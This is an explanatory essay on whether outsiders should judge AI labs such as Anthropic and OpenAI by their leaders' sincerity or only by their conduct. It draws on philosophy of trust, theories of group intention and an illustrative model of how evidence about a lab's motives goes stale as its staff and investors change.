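# Whether outsiders should judge AI labs by their sincerity or only by their conduct

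## What outsiders are asked to judge about an AI lab

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their leaders say that the technology could do grave harm and that they build it partly to make it safer. Outsiders, who can't see a lab's internal deliberations, have to decide how to judge that claim before they take a job at a lab, give it money, recommend it or write rules for it. Some ask whether the lab is sincerely motivated by safety. Others hold that a company has no single motive and that its people change, so only its verifiable conduct, and the effect of that conduct on the risk, should count.

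Both views appeared in an online argument in late November 2025. Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, published a long post calling Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, untrustworthy. Most of his charges concerned the company's conduct. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors the impression that the company would not release models more capable than its competitors' best, and that it later released such models. He also accused the company of dropping commitments from its safety policy without announcing it, and of lobbying to weaken the kind of laws that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in the Senate.

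Samin drew a conclusion about motive from this. He argued that Anthropic's leaders always had good-sounding reasons for revising their views, but that the revisions kept moving toward less caution, while people who are simply learning should sometimes move the other way. However, steadily rising competitive pressure would also push sincere leaders in one direction, so the pattern is evidence of some steady force without showing which one. An Anthropic employee replied that he accepted some of the facts but not the framing, and that he had non-public information pointing in very different directions, which outsiders had no way to check.

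One reader thought the evidence worth collecting but complained that Samin had skipped the main question of how far the gaps between Anthropic's statements and actions pointed to deception, and how far to leaders who had changed their minds. He also wanted to know whether Anthropic was being compared with other labs, companies in general or people in general, since "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison. Another reader replied that intent didn't matter. In that reader's view, Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and outsiders needed to know whether to expect it to keep its commitments when it had incentives to break them. By then, participants were speculating about the motives of both Anthropic and Samin.

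The main disagreement in the exchange is whether these two questions can be answered separately. A lab's leaders probably will not keep their next promise if they abandoned the last one because it had become expensive, but they may if they abandoned it because they learned that it did no good.

### Motive, conduct and effect on risk

A lab's motive is its reason for acting. Its conduct is what it does, including keeping or breaking promises, running tests, releasing or delaying models, and lobbying. Its effect on risk is how much this conduct changes the chance of serious harm from AI. Outsiders can observe at least the public part of a lab's conduct, but they have to infer its motive. They also have to estimate its effect on risk, because that depends on what would have happened if the lab had acted otherwise.

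Outsiders may be asked to judge a lab's motives, its conduct or its effect on risk, and one can be good while another is bad. Suppose a lab finishes a model in March but does not release it until June. If its leaders delay out of real concern, test the model honestly and publish what they find, their motive and conduct are good. The delay may still increase risk, because customers who won't wait may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards. If the leaders instead care only about an approaching share sale, which a scandal would spoil, but their testers use the three months to find and fix a dangerous flaw, the motive is poor and the effect is good. Or the leaders may delay because the model frightens them, but tell customers and regulators that they are short of computer chips. Their motive may be admirable and the delay may lower the risk, but they have deceived people who rely on the lab's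 word.

A sincere lab would give weight to safety even when doing so brought it no advantage, whereas a self-interested lab would act safely only when this helped its finances, reputation or power. The two can behave identically as long as safety is to their advantage, which it often is in this industry. A Fortune profile of Anthropic credits the company's emphasis on trust and caution with helping it gain business customers, though the same emphasis has also brought it into conflict with officials in the Trump administration. One would therefore expect either kind of lab to act carefully toward corporate customers.

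### Why labs invite questions about their motives

Few industries ask the public to consider why a company exists. AI labs do, largely because of how OpenAI and Anthropic began.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. Its early supporters had grounds to think of it as something other than a business, and some now regret having done so. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, said in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, that many people felt "duped and burned" by OpenAI, and that to some extent he did too. He guessed that it had kept about 40 percent of its early promises. Such feelings explain much of the suspicion that later labs have met.

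Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made their reasons part of the new company's identity. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the founders all believed that making models larger would keep improving them, but that size alone would not give a model the right values, so safety needed separate work. He added that they "really trusted each other". His host at the Council on Foreign Relations introduced Anthropic as a "mission-first public benefit corporation". A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders' interests.

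Amodei has also argued for judging motives, more bluntly than most outsiders do. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said on the Big Technology podcast of July 30, 2025 that he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, but people above him made the decisions about governance, safety studies and when to release models. He said that working for "someone whose motivations are not sincere" means contributing to something bad. This is one side's account of a quarrel between competitors, but it does contain an argument for considering motives. Even a senior researcher could not control the decisions that mattered most to him, so he had to depend on the motives of the people who could.

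By 2026 Amodei was pointing the public to a different test. He told Bloomberg that success in the market and in "the court of public opinion" would count for more than any drama about who left and why (Business Today, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in August that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would strike people as deceptive, and that what would work "is actually curing cancer". The two positions are compatible, since an employee deciding whom to work under and a citizen deciding whom to believe have different information. But a cure for cancer would be evidence of what the technology can do for people, and would have very little bearing on whether the company that produced it had made a catastrophe more or less likely.

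Labs also invite judgment by publishing promises. A safety framework is a policy stating which safeguards a lab will apply when its models reach given capabilities. For example, if a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the lab commits to making the model's protections hard to get around. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues expected labs to revise these policies openly and often, while many readers took them for ironclad commitments. Critics can therefore see betrayal in a revision that the lab sees as learning, as happened again when Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026.

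### Relying on a lab and trusting it

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance. Relying on someone means expecting certain behavior from them. Trust, for Baier, adds the expectation that they will act out of good will toward the person who trusts them. This distinction closely fits the dispute over whether to judge AI labs by their sincerity or only by their conduct.

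Baier's main example is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to buy food, so they go on relying on the shop. They can count on poisoners to fear the new security guards, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits. But they trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. She adds that customers may trust him to want this at least as long as it does not get in the way of larger profits.

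That qualification complicates the question of whether a lab is sincere. A lab could meet the definition of sincerity by giving safety some weight where it gained nothing by doing so, yet still give way as soon as safety meant losing an important contract. As Baier points out, a person who depends on another's good will is vulnerable to its limits. An outsider who judges motive needs to know both whether the lab cares about safety and how much it would give up for it.

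Broken trust can also justify a moral complaint, which a failure of mere reliance does not. Kant's neighbors told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, if a lab stops publishing its test results, someone who expected publication only because customers demanded it has just made a wrong forecast. Someone who joined the lab because its leaders said they cared about the public also has a moral complaint.

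Good will is not enough for trustworthiness even on this account. Baier treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing. She describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts to paint it. However kind her intentions, the babysitter has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted her with redecorating the nursery. The same objection would apply to a lab whose leaders sincerely want to protect humanity and therefore make large decisions that nobody entrusted to them.

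The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts Baier with Katherine Hawley, who denies that the motives or good will of the trusted person separate trust from reliance. Hawley argues that we trust people when we believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it. On her account, the reader who asked only whether Anthropic would keep its promises was asking about trust, whereas on Baier's account he was asking about reliance.

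### What each outsider needs to predict

A recruit gives a lab years of skilled work, which makes the lab more capable whatever its leaders later do with that capability. She needs to predict other people's decisions, some in situations that have not yet arisen. She can leave, but that helps only if she notices in time that something has changed. Samin urged Anthropic's staff to write down in advance what evidence would make them quit, and the employee who answered him said he already kept such written red lines.

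In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky advises recruits not to base their decision on any one pledge or governance mechanism. He would take them through about twenty things Anthropic has done, compare these with what its competitors have done, and let them judge the whole record. He thinks that how leaders have made decisions probably matters more than how they talk, and that outsiders can learn enough from the news to form an opinion. In his view, anyone who cannot make this judgment should trust no AI company, but can still do useful work on safety. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. His advice suits a company that is more careful than its rivals, even if it is still careless.

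Funders usually cannot take their money back, so they need to predict what the lab will do after it has spent their contribution and larger investors with other priorities have arrived. A philanthropic investor who believed he was paying for safety research behind the frontier would need to know whether the lab was committed to staying there or only planned to that year.

A journalist, career adviser or public figure who endorses an AI lab makes it more credible to people who may act on the endorsement years later. The endorser has to predict whether what they said about the lab will still be true by then, and can do little to correct it once people have changed jobs because of it.

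A regulator faces a different task, because a rule applies to every lab, including labs whose leaders don't claim good intentions and labs that don't exist yet. The regulator needs to predict how companies will behave under the rule, how they might evade it and whether inspectors would notice. This hardly involves trust in Baier's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, because those others have no room to prove themselves trustworthy.

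### The two positions

One reason to judge an AI lab's motives is that its promises don't cover every decision it makes. A lab must decide how hard to look for a flaw, how to read an ambiguous test result and how early to warn a government, and outsiders will rarely see it make these decisions. The outcomes depend largely on the motives of the people in charge. If safety has been profitable all along, the lab's past conduct is a weak guide to its future conduct, because a sincere lab and a self-interested one could have left the same record. To predict what the lab will do when safety becomes expensive, outsiders therefore have to form some view, however uncertain, of why it has behaved well so far.

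Those who would judge labs only by their conduct argue that outsiders can't observe a lab's motives, and that a lab seeking money and recruits has good reason to profess good motives whether or not it has them. Some critics call trusting a company a category mistake, because its executives, directors, investors and staff push it toward different goals. Sincere leaders may also resign or give in to pressure. Conduct leaves evidence that a lab's supporters and opponents can both check, and outsiders can attach penalties to a broken promise no matter who is in charge. A dangerous model does the same damage whatever its makers intended. On this view, if a lab has already broken promises under competitive pressure, outsiders know enough about its promises, and investigating its leaders' sincerity would only delay a decision.

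## Whether a company can have a sincere motive

One commenter on Samin's post thought the argument about trusting Anthropic rested on a confusion, because it was "sort of a type error" to treat the company as something one could trust or not. In programming, a type error means using the wrong kind of thing in an operation, such as dividing a word by a number. Anthropic has executives, employees, directors, contractors and investors, as well as the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who appoint some of the directors. These people influence different things the company does, so no single person's motives are Anthropic's.

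In the same exchange, the commenter also criticized Anthropic, saying that most of its staff trusted it too much and that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting whether they would push the frontier of AI capabilities. But the commenter thought that people mainly talk about trusting Anthropic when they are deciding whether it would be good for the company to become more powerful, for instance through their own work there. That decision depends partly on things unrelated to honesty, such as how worried the leaders are that an AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend.

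Another commenter agreed only in part. This commenter accepted that a company or a government is not one coherent individual, and that anyone who wants to predict what it will do has to look at the factions and people within it. But the commenter argued that a company still makes decisions, and outsiders can either trust it to do what it says or not. The commenter added that a company may be untrustworthy even if each of the people in charge of it can be trusted. Someone replied that they found little to disagree with.

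A company, like a car, can be unreliable without having a bad motive, or any motive. But someone who calls a lab sincere is claiming that it acts for a reason and that safety is at least part of that reason. Political scientists, lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether groups can have reasons of their own, and much of that argument has been about legislatures and courts.

### The case against collective motives

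The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992) that the idea of legislative intent contradicts itself. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, traces two arguments to Shepsle, one about what a majority prefers and the other about why its members vote as they do.

The argument about preferences starts from the fact that a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X all at once. Suppose three executives at a lab must choose between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to a few customers and delaying it. They rank the options as follows:

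| Executive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full release | Limited release | Delay |
| 2 | Limited release | Delay | Full release |
| 3 | Delay | Full release | Limited release |

Two of the three prefer a full release to a limited one, two prefer a limited release to a delay, and two prefer a delay to a full release. Every option loses to some other option, so the voting could go on forever. If the chair holds only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, the option she saves for the second vote always wins. An outsider who hears that the lab chose to delay may therefore have learned only how the chair arranged the votes. Shepsle concluded that nobody can separate the will of the majority from the maneuvers of whoever sets the agenda.

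Vote trading makes the record even harder to interpret, as Frank Easterbrook has argued about legislatures. An executive who does not care about a delay may support it in return for a larger budget. The minutes will then show a unanimous vote, and outsiders will not know that anyone disagreed.

Shepsle's argument about reasons applies even when everyone prefers the same thing. Doerfler gives the example of two legislators who support the same policy, one because she thinks it will work and the other because she thinks it will fail but look good. Similarly, one director may vote to delay a model because it frightens her, another because he fears a lawsuit and a third because the marketing campaign isn't ready. The statement "the lab delayed the model for the sake of safety" describes only the first director's reason.

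Graham Allison reached a related conclusion about governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. People usually explain what a government did by asking what purpose a single rational actor would have had in doing it, and Allison offered two other models. In his organizational model, a government's action largely results from departments following their established routines. In his bureaucratic model, it results from bargaining among officials whose jobs give them different interests, and it may be something that none of them wanted. If a lab tests a model for only two weeks, the reason may be that the testing team has always had two weeks, or that two weeks was a compromise between a head of safety who wanted four and a head of sales who wanted no testing. In either case, an outsider can't find out what the lab meant by the short test, because nobody had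 a purpose in making it that short.

These arguments have limits. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, observes that very different schools of legal thought share the skepticism, but he describes it as a view about the difficult issues that typically end up in court. Few would deny that Congress intends to pass the bills it passes. Similarly, a lab that releases a model surely intended to release it. The difficulty arises when outsiders ask why the lab released it, or what it would have done if the tests had gone badly, which is what someone who wonders about its sincerity wants to know.

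### Why a company differs from Congress

Some critics replied that voting cycles are rarer in real legislatures than the theory predicts. The linguist Timothy Grinsell points out that individuals can have cyclic preferences too. Someone who compares three meals by sugar, salt and fat may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, but nobody concludes that she has no intentions. Stephen Breyer, then a Supreme Court justice, appealed to the fact that people ordinarily attribute intentions to companies, armies and towns without difficulty.

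Doerfler thinks both sides have missed the main problem, because both assume that a group's intention must be some sum of its members' intentions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that matching intentions aren't enough for a shared one. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park both intend to walk through it, but they aren't taking a walk together. Matching intentions aren't necessary either. A company's members share an intention to leave legal strategy to the general counsel, so if the general counsel decides to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle it, even if most people there have never heard of the suit.

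Doerfler thinks Congress has no comparable arrangement. Its members have not agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as those of Congress, and they have no way to reconcile what the original drafters meant with what the people who wrote later amendments meant. He is therefore skeptical about congressional intent, but his reason mostly doesn't apply to companies. If a lab's board has handed release decisions to its chief executive, for example, the lab can intend what the chief executive intends.

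This makes it easier to attribute intentions to a lab than motives. The general counsel may settle because the company's case is weak or because he wants to go on vacation. The company has authorized him to act on the first kind of reason but not the second, so it would be odd to say that the company settled to give him a vacation. Likewise, if a chief executive delays a model out of private fear, the company does not necessarily have that motive. It depends on whether the board asked the chief executive to weigh the danger to the public, or only to decide when a release would be good for the business.

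### Groups that reason for themselves

Peter French, an early defender of the view that corporations are moral agents, thought that a company's structure could give it reasons of its own. A corporation has a chart of offices and rules that determine which decisions count as the corporation's. When a decision passes through this structure and fits established policies, French argued, the company has acted for a corporate reason, whatever private reasons its managers had.

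Philip Pettit and Christian List give the best-known argument that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). The argument starts from a puzzle about courts that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified. Pettit generalizes the puzzle in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) and calls it the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a lab has three directors, who agree that they should pause work on a model if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and only then. They judge the matter as follows:

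| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the lab pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director reasons correctly. B thinks the model is dangerous but has adequate safeguards, and C thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless. Yet the board as a whole holds that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, and still decides not to pause, which contradicts its own rule. This happens because a different majority supports each premise, and only A belongs to both.

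The outcome depends on what the directors vote on. In a conclusion-based procedure, each director decides privately whether the lab should pause, and they vote only on that question. The lab carries on by two votes to one. In a premise-based procedure, the chair takes one vote on the danger and another on the safeguards, then applies the agreed rule to the results. The lab then pauses, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

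Pettit gives another example in which the gap is wider. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so voting on each one separately would commit the company to a safety measure that none of them supports.

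Suppose an outsider obtains the minutes of the three directors' meeting. If they voted only on the pause, she can say that the board decided against it but not why, because no reason for carrying on had a majority. If she also learns how they judged the premises, she will see that most of the board thought the model dangerous, that most thought the safeguards inadequate, and that the lab went ahead anyway. All three directors may have cared a great deal and voted honestly, even though this record makes the board look as if it doesn't care. If the board used the premise-based procedure, she can state its view and its reasons, but she would be wrong to infer that most of the directors wanted to pause.

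A board can also make its views consistent by giving up a premise. The three directors could keep both their decision to carry on and their finding that the model is dangerous, and record that the safeguards are adequate, which only B believes. Pettit treats this as a legitimate way for a group to restore consistency. But an outsider couldn't tell this board from one that had decided what it wanted and adjusted its findings to fit.

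Pettit argues that the dilemma is more likely to arise over a series of meetings than in a single one. A group decides two matters at different times, perhaps with different members persuaded by different considerations, and later faces a question that those decisions have already settled. It must then either follow its earlier decisions or vote again and risk contradicting itself. A lab with a safety framework is in this position, because the framework amounts to a promise to decide by premises. If the directors take a fresh vote on the release date, they may break that promise even if none of them has changed their mind.

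Pettit concludes that a group can't both fully reflect its members' views on every issue and be sure of being consistent. He argues that a group that avows purposes is bound to choose consistency, and so will form judgments that differ from its members' own. He thinks such a group deserves to be called an agent with a mind of its own, although he denies that it has any collective consciousness.

One can accept the voting result without accepting that groups have minds. Some critics think that a group that must override its members' judgments to stay consistent is less like a rational individual, not more. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes to settle the question for the US Supreme Court by looking at how later cases use its decisions. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, it may state premises that only a minority of the justices supported. If these had as much force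 in later cases as rationales that a majority supported, that would be evidence that the Court has a mind of its own. If the majority's rationales had more force, the Court's view would look like a summary of what most justices thought. Outsiders could similarly check whether a lab's later decisions follow the reasons it officially gave or the reasons most of its directors held.

### Company statements and company lies

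To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something you believe is false in order to deceive. A company can issue a false statement, but to lie it must also believe the statement is false. It is easy to attribute that belief to a company when the people who control the statement all disbelieve it and all want to mislead, as when a lab's leaders blame a delay on a chip shortage that they know is not the cause.

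A company's beliefs are harder to identify when its official position differs from its members' opinions. Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members have jointly accepted as the group's view. Suppose every director doubts that a model is safe, but the board agrees to treat "the model is safe" as the company's position because customers want to hear it. On this account, the company believes the model is safe, so it isn't lying when it tells customers so. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that such accounts can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies. She ties a group's beliefs more closely to what its members believe, especially those with authority over the matter.

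The example of the three directors shows that even this may not settle every case. Suppose the board voted to carry on and sends B to explain the decision. B tells reporters that the safeguards are adequate, which she believes but A and C do not. She isn't lying, and nobody has told her to deceive anyone, but people who assume she speaks for the board will be misled about what it thinks. Her evident sincerity will make this worse, because it is real but isn't evidence of what A and C believe.

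In her 2017 chapter *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley discusses Lackey's view that when a group speaks through a spokesperson, the group's testimony is just the spokesperson's testimony. Hawley accepts that this may be right about how much evidence the statement provides, but she denies that it makes the spokesperson answerable for the statement's truth. A spokesperson's duty is to do her job properly, and if anyone has taken responsibility for the truth of what she says, it is the group.

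Hawley then asks whether outsiders need to suppose that a group can take such responsibility. She thinks the difference between trustworthiness and mere reliability matters morally between individuals, but she argues that people can manage with reliability alone when they deal with groups. She compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. Nobody thinks the machine has promised anything, but its designers, operators and maintainers can be careless, and others can blame them for it. People can resent them without knowing who they are, just as they can resent whoever wrote graffiti on their front door. On this view, if a lab's safety report turned out to be false, outsiders could be angry at whoever chose the tests, summarized the results or approved the text, without having to decide whether the lab itself had betrayed them.

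Organizations whose purpose is to mislead pose a problem for this view, because everyone in a propaganda agency may be doing their job well. Lackey's work on group lies suggests that such groups are untrustworthy and not just unreliable. Hawley replies that one may still blame the individuals who set up the agency or keep it running.

She calls her answer tentative, says that her arguments are not conclusive and allows that a better theory of groups might show that they can be trustworthy after all, so it would be a mistake to cite her as having proved that no company can be. She does claim that those who want to apply the distinction to groups now have to show why they need it. She also argues that people can simply require institutions to be reliable in the ways that matter to them, but she is confident of this only for public institutions. A regulator might be able to impose such a requirement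 on a private lab, but a recruit can't.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, agrees that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof but thinks an account of trust based on commitments can meet it. Bennett holds that to trust someone is to rely on them because one thinks well of how they make practical decisions, above all of their commitments and their capacity to act on them. If a company can have commitments and act on them, outsiders can trust it in this sense without believing that it has feelings. But they would have to examine how the company makes and keeps its commitments, as they would to check whether it was reliable.

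### Four things "the lab is sincere" can mean

People who call a lab sincere may be talking about most of its members, its leaders, a commitment its members share, or the way it makes decisions. Evidence for one of these claims may be useless for another, and the skeptical arguments are stronger against some of them than others.

**Most members are sincere.** Doerfler notes that "Congress is out of touch" is usually a remark about typical members of Congress, as "ravens are black" is about typical ravens. "The lab is sincere" can likewise be a remark about the lab's typical members. Anonymous surveys would test this claim, as would private conversations with current and former staff who have nothing to gain from the company's good name. Shepsle's arguments don't apply to it, because it attributes no motive to the company as a whole. But it is a poor guide to the company's conduct. All three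 directors in the example may be sincere, and the lab still goes ahead with a model that most of them consider dangerous. Most employees also have no vote on a release. A recruit who has met thirty thoughtful researchers at a lab has therefore learned much more about her future colleagues than about what the company will do.

Most people who call a company sincere probably mean that its leaders are sincere. Samin's post was largely about the leaders, as one commenter pointed out in reply to the charge of a type error. Leaders are people, so they can have motives. Evidence of those motives could include what they wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it, what they argued for in meetings, and what they did with decisions that were theirs alone. A company usually has several leaders, and their motives may differ, but an outsider can judge them one at a time.

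Shepsle's argument even gives outsiders a reason to care about certain leaders' motives. If the result of a vote depends on the order of the options, the motives of whoever sets that order matter more than those of the other voters. Doerfler's point about delegation gives another reason, since a leader's intention can be the company's when the company has left the decision to that leader. This second reason doesn't apply to decisions that the board or the investors have kept for themselves, and a judgment about particular leaders applies only while they are in charge.

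**The members are jointly committed to safety.** In Gilbert's account, people make a joint commitment when they all openly show one another that they are ready to take part. Two people out for a walk together have done this, unlike strangers walking in the same park. A lab whose staff had committed themselves to safety in this way would be more than a collection of people who each happened to care about it. Hawley reports that Miranda Fricker uses the same idea to explain how a group can vouch for what it says, through its members' joint commitment to being trustworthy.

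One could look for such a commitment in how members handle disagreement. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of shared action, imagines two people who intend to go to New York together, one by the local train and the other by Amtrak. If they share the intention, they will normally bargain or adjust until their plans fit. At a lab, some staff may want to make AI safer by building the most capable models first, and others by slowing everyone down. If they share a commitment, each camp should be able to appeal to it against the other, and each should sometimes give way. The more powerful camp will simply proceed if all they share is a slogan.

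The argument about voting cycles does not defeat this reading, because a joint commitment isn't a sum of preferences. But the reading is still demanding. Doerfler requires that enough members each intend that "we" do the thing, know that the others intend it too, and mean to coordinate. He finds that members of Congress rarely meet these conditions for anything more specific than passing the text in front of them. A lab's staff may well meet them for a general aim such as developing AI safely, but are much less likely to meet them for a decision to give up a year's revenue after an ambiguous test. The investors may never have joined the commitment. Hawley adds that people can jointly commit to deceiving the public, so outsiders have to find out both whether the members made a commitment and what they committed to.

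**The decision procedures reliably respond to reasons of safety.** On this reading, a lab is sincere if evidence of danger reaches the people who can act on it and changes what the lab does, even when the change is expensive. One test is whether a model with bad test results gets a later release or stronger safeguards than a model with good results. Another is whether the person who receives the bad results can stop the release without asking someone responsible for revenue. According to a summary of his post in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Samin called Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence, and saw no clear account of how the company would ever decide to halt. If he is right, that counts against Anthropic's sincerity on this reading, however sincere its leaders are.

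The skeptical arguments can't show that this reading makes no sense, because it doesn't require the members to agree on their reasons or even to have good ones. Allison's organizational model supports it, since a company that acts by routine can have a routine for stopping. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* defends legislative intent in a similar way, dismissing the usual objection as "cheap intent skepticism". It argues that groups do make decisions, and that a group's intent is the meaning of those decisions, which we find in the context of the decisions rather than in imagined minds.

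The skeptics can show that a particular lab fails the test. If the chair can get any result by reordering the votes, the lab's decisions depend on the chair rather than the danger. If a lab's framework promises a pause after certain findings, but its directors vote only on whether to pause, the result may not reflect those findings.

This last reading comes close to a test of conduct, because all the evidence for it is what the lab does, and the result could be the same if nobody there cared about safety. Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law, imagines a homeowner who pays two contractors to do whatever he tells them. One scrapes off the old paint, the other applies the new, and neither cares about the house. Shapiro says that they have intentionally painted it together. Doerfler objects that the painted house is only a foreseeable result of what each man did for money. Either way, the house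 gets painted. A lab could similarly have testers who want only their salaries, a safety officer who wants only a promotion, and rules that turn their work into a pause whenever a model is dangerous. Hawley raises the same possibility when she objects that Fricker's account leaves out trustworthy organizations whose employees merely follow the right procedures.

It would be strange to call such a lab sincere in the ordinary sense, but it could still meet the definition of a sincere lab, which depends only on how much weight the lab gives to safety. To find out whether it does, an outsider needs to see decisions in which safety and profit conflicted. The procedures can also change, so an outsider who has checked them knows how the lab will decide only while they stay the same. Whether they do depends partly on what the people with the power to change them want.

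## Whether evidence of motive survives changes of leaders and staff

A recruit who decides in 2026 that a lab is sincere may still be working there in 2031. By then the lab may have different leaders, several times as many employees, and shareholders who care mainly about returns. Her evidence is about the lab as it was in 2026, so she needs some idea of how quickly that evidence goes out of date.

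Suppose that in any given year a sincere lab has probability *a* of becoming self-interested, and a self-interested lab has probability *b* of becoming sincere. If *p* is the probability that a lab is sincere today, the probability that it is sincere a year from now is *p*(1 - *a*) + (1 - *p*)*b*. The first term is the probability that the lab is sincere now and stays so, and the second is the probability that it is self-interested now and changes.

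Repeating this step moves the probability toward s = b/(a + b), the level at which the two kinds of change cancel out. Each year multiplies the remaining distance from s by (1 - a - b), so after t years the probability is:

s + (p - s)(1 - a - b)^t

Nobody has measured a or b for an AI lab, so any numbers are illustrative. If a is 0.15 and b is 0.05, then s is 0.25 and the distance shrinks by a fifth every year. The table shows two labs with these rates. An outsider now thinks the first is very probably sincere and has no idea whether the second is.

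| Years from now | Lab that starts at 0.9 | Lab that starts at 0.5 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 4 |

The outsider may have spent months finding out which lab had the better leaders. After five years, most of what she learned no longer helps her tell the two labs apart.

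When a decision is far off, the rates of change can matter more than the starting point. A third lab might start at only 0.7 but have a 3 percent chance each year of losing its sincerity, with the same b as the others. It would overtake the first lab within two years and still be at 0.67 after five. A funder who can't take her money back should therefore spend less time examining what the leaders want today and more examining what could change or replace them.

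The model simplifies by treating sincerity as something a lab either has or lacks. It also assumes that outsiders learn nothing new over time, though a recruit who looks again every year can start from a fresh estimate each time. Finally, it treats every year as equally risky, but a lab is probably most likely to change when safety is most expensive, which is when outsiders most need to know its motives.

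### What makes a lab more likely to change

The overall opinion of a lab's staff can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers would delay a release to run more tests. If 20 of those 60 lose an argument about a release and resign, only half of the remaining 80 would favor delaying the next one. The people who care most about safety have the strongest reason to leave when they lose, so these departures tend to reduce the share of staff who favor caution.

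Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had fired him left the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

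Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then regretted it, resigned in May, and so did Jan Leike. The two had led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, estimated in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had gone. In October Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on preparing for advanced AI, left, and OpenAI broke up his team.

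An outsider who trusted OpenAI in 2022 because of its safety researchers would have needed to reassess that trust by the end of 2024, after several of them had left. The departures don't prove that the remaining leaders were insincere, since people also leave over tactics, credit and pay. Outsiders also heard less about the reasons than they might have, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it in May 2024. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, followed in August. Resignations that raised doubts about OpenAI's motives may therefore have eased doubts about Anthropic's.

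In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter saying that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions. In the same month OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its members to other jobs. One resignation is weak evidence about a company of several thousand people, but a departing employee's public explanation is more informative than a count of resignations.

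Hiring changes a lab more gradually. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's stock-market filing. Most of them can't have known the founders when the company was small. People who join a famous and well-paid company may care less about its mission than people who joined a risky one, which would raise a. A lab can limit this by choosing recruits partly for their concern about safety, and its reputation may attract such people anyway.

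New investors matter mainly through what they can demand and what the company owes. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a public offering that raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It earned about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Even without pressure from shareholders, a company with such commitments would find it hard to hold back a model that could help pay for them.

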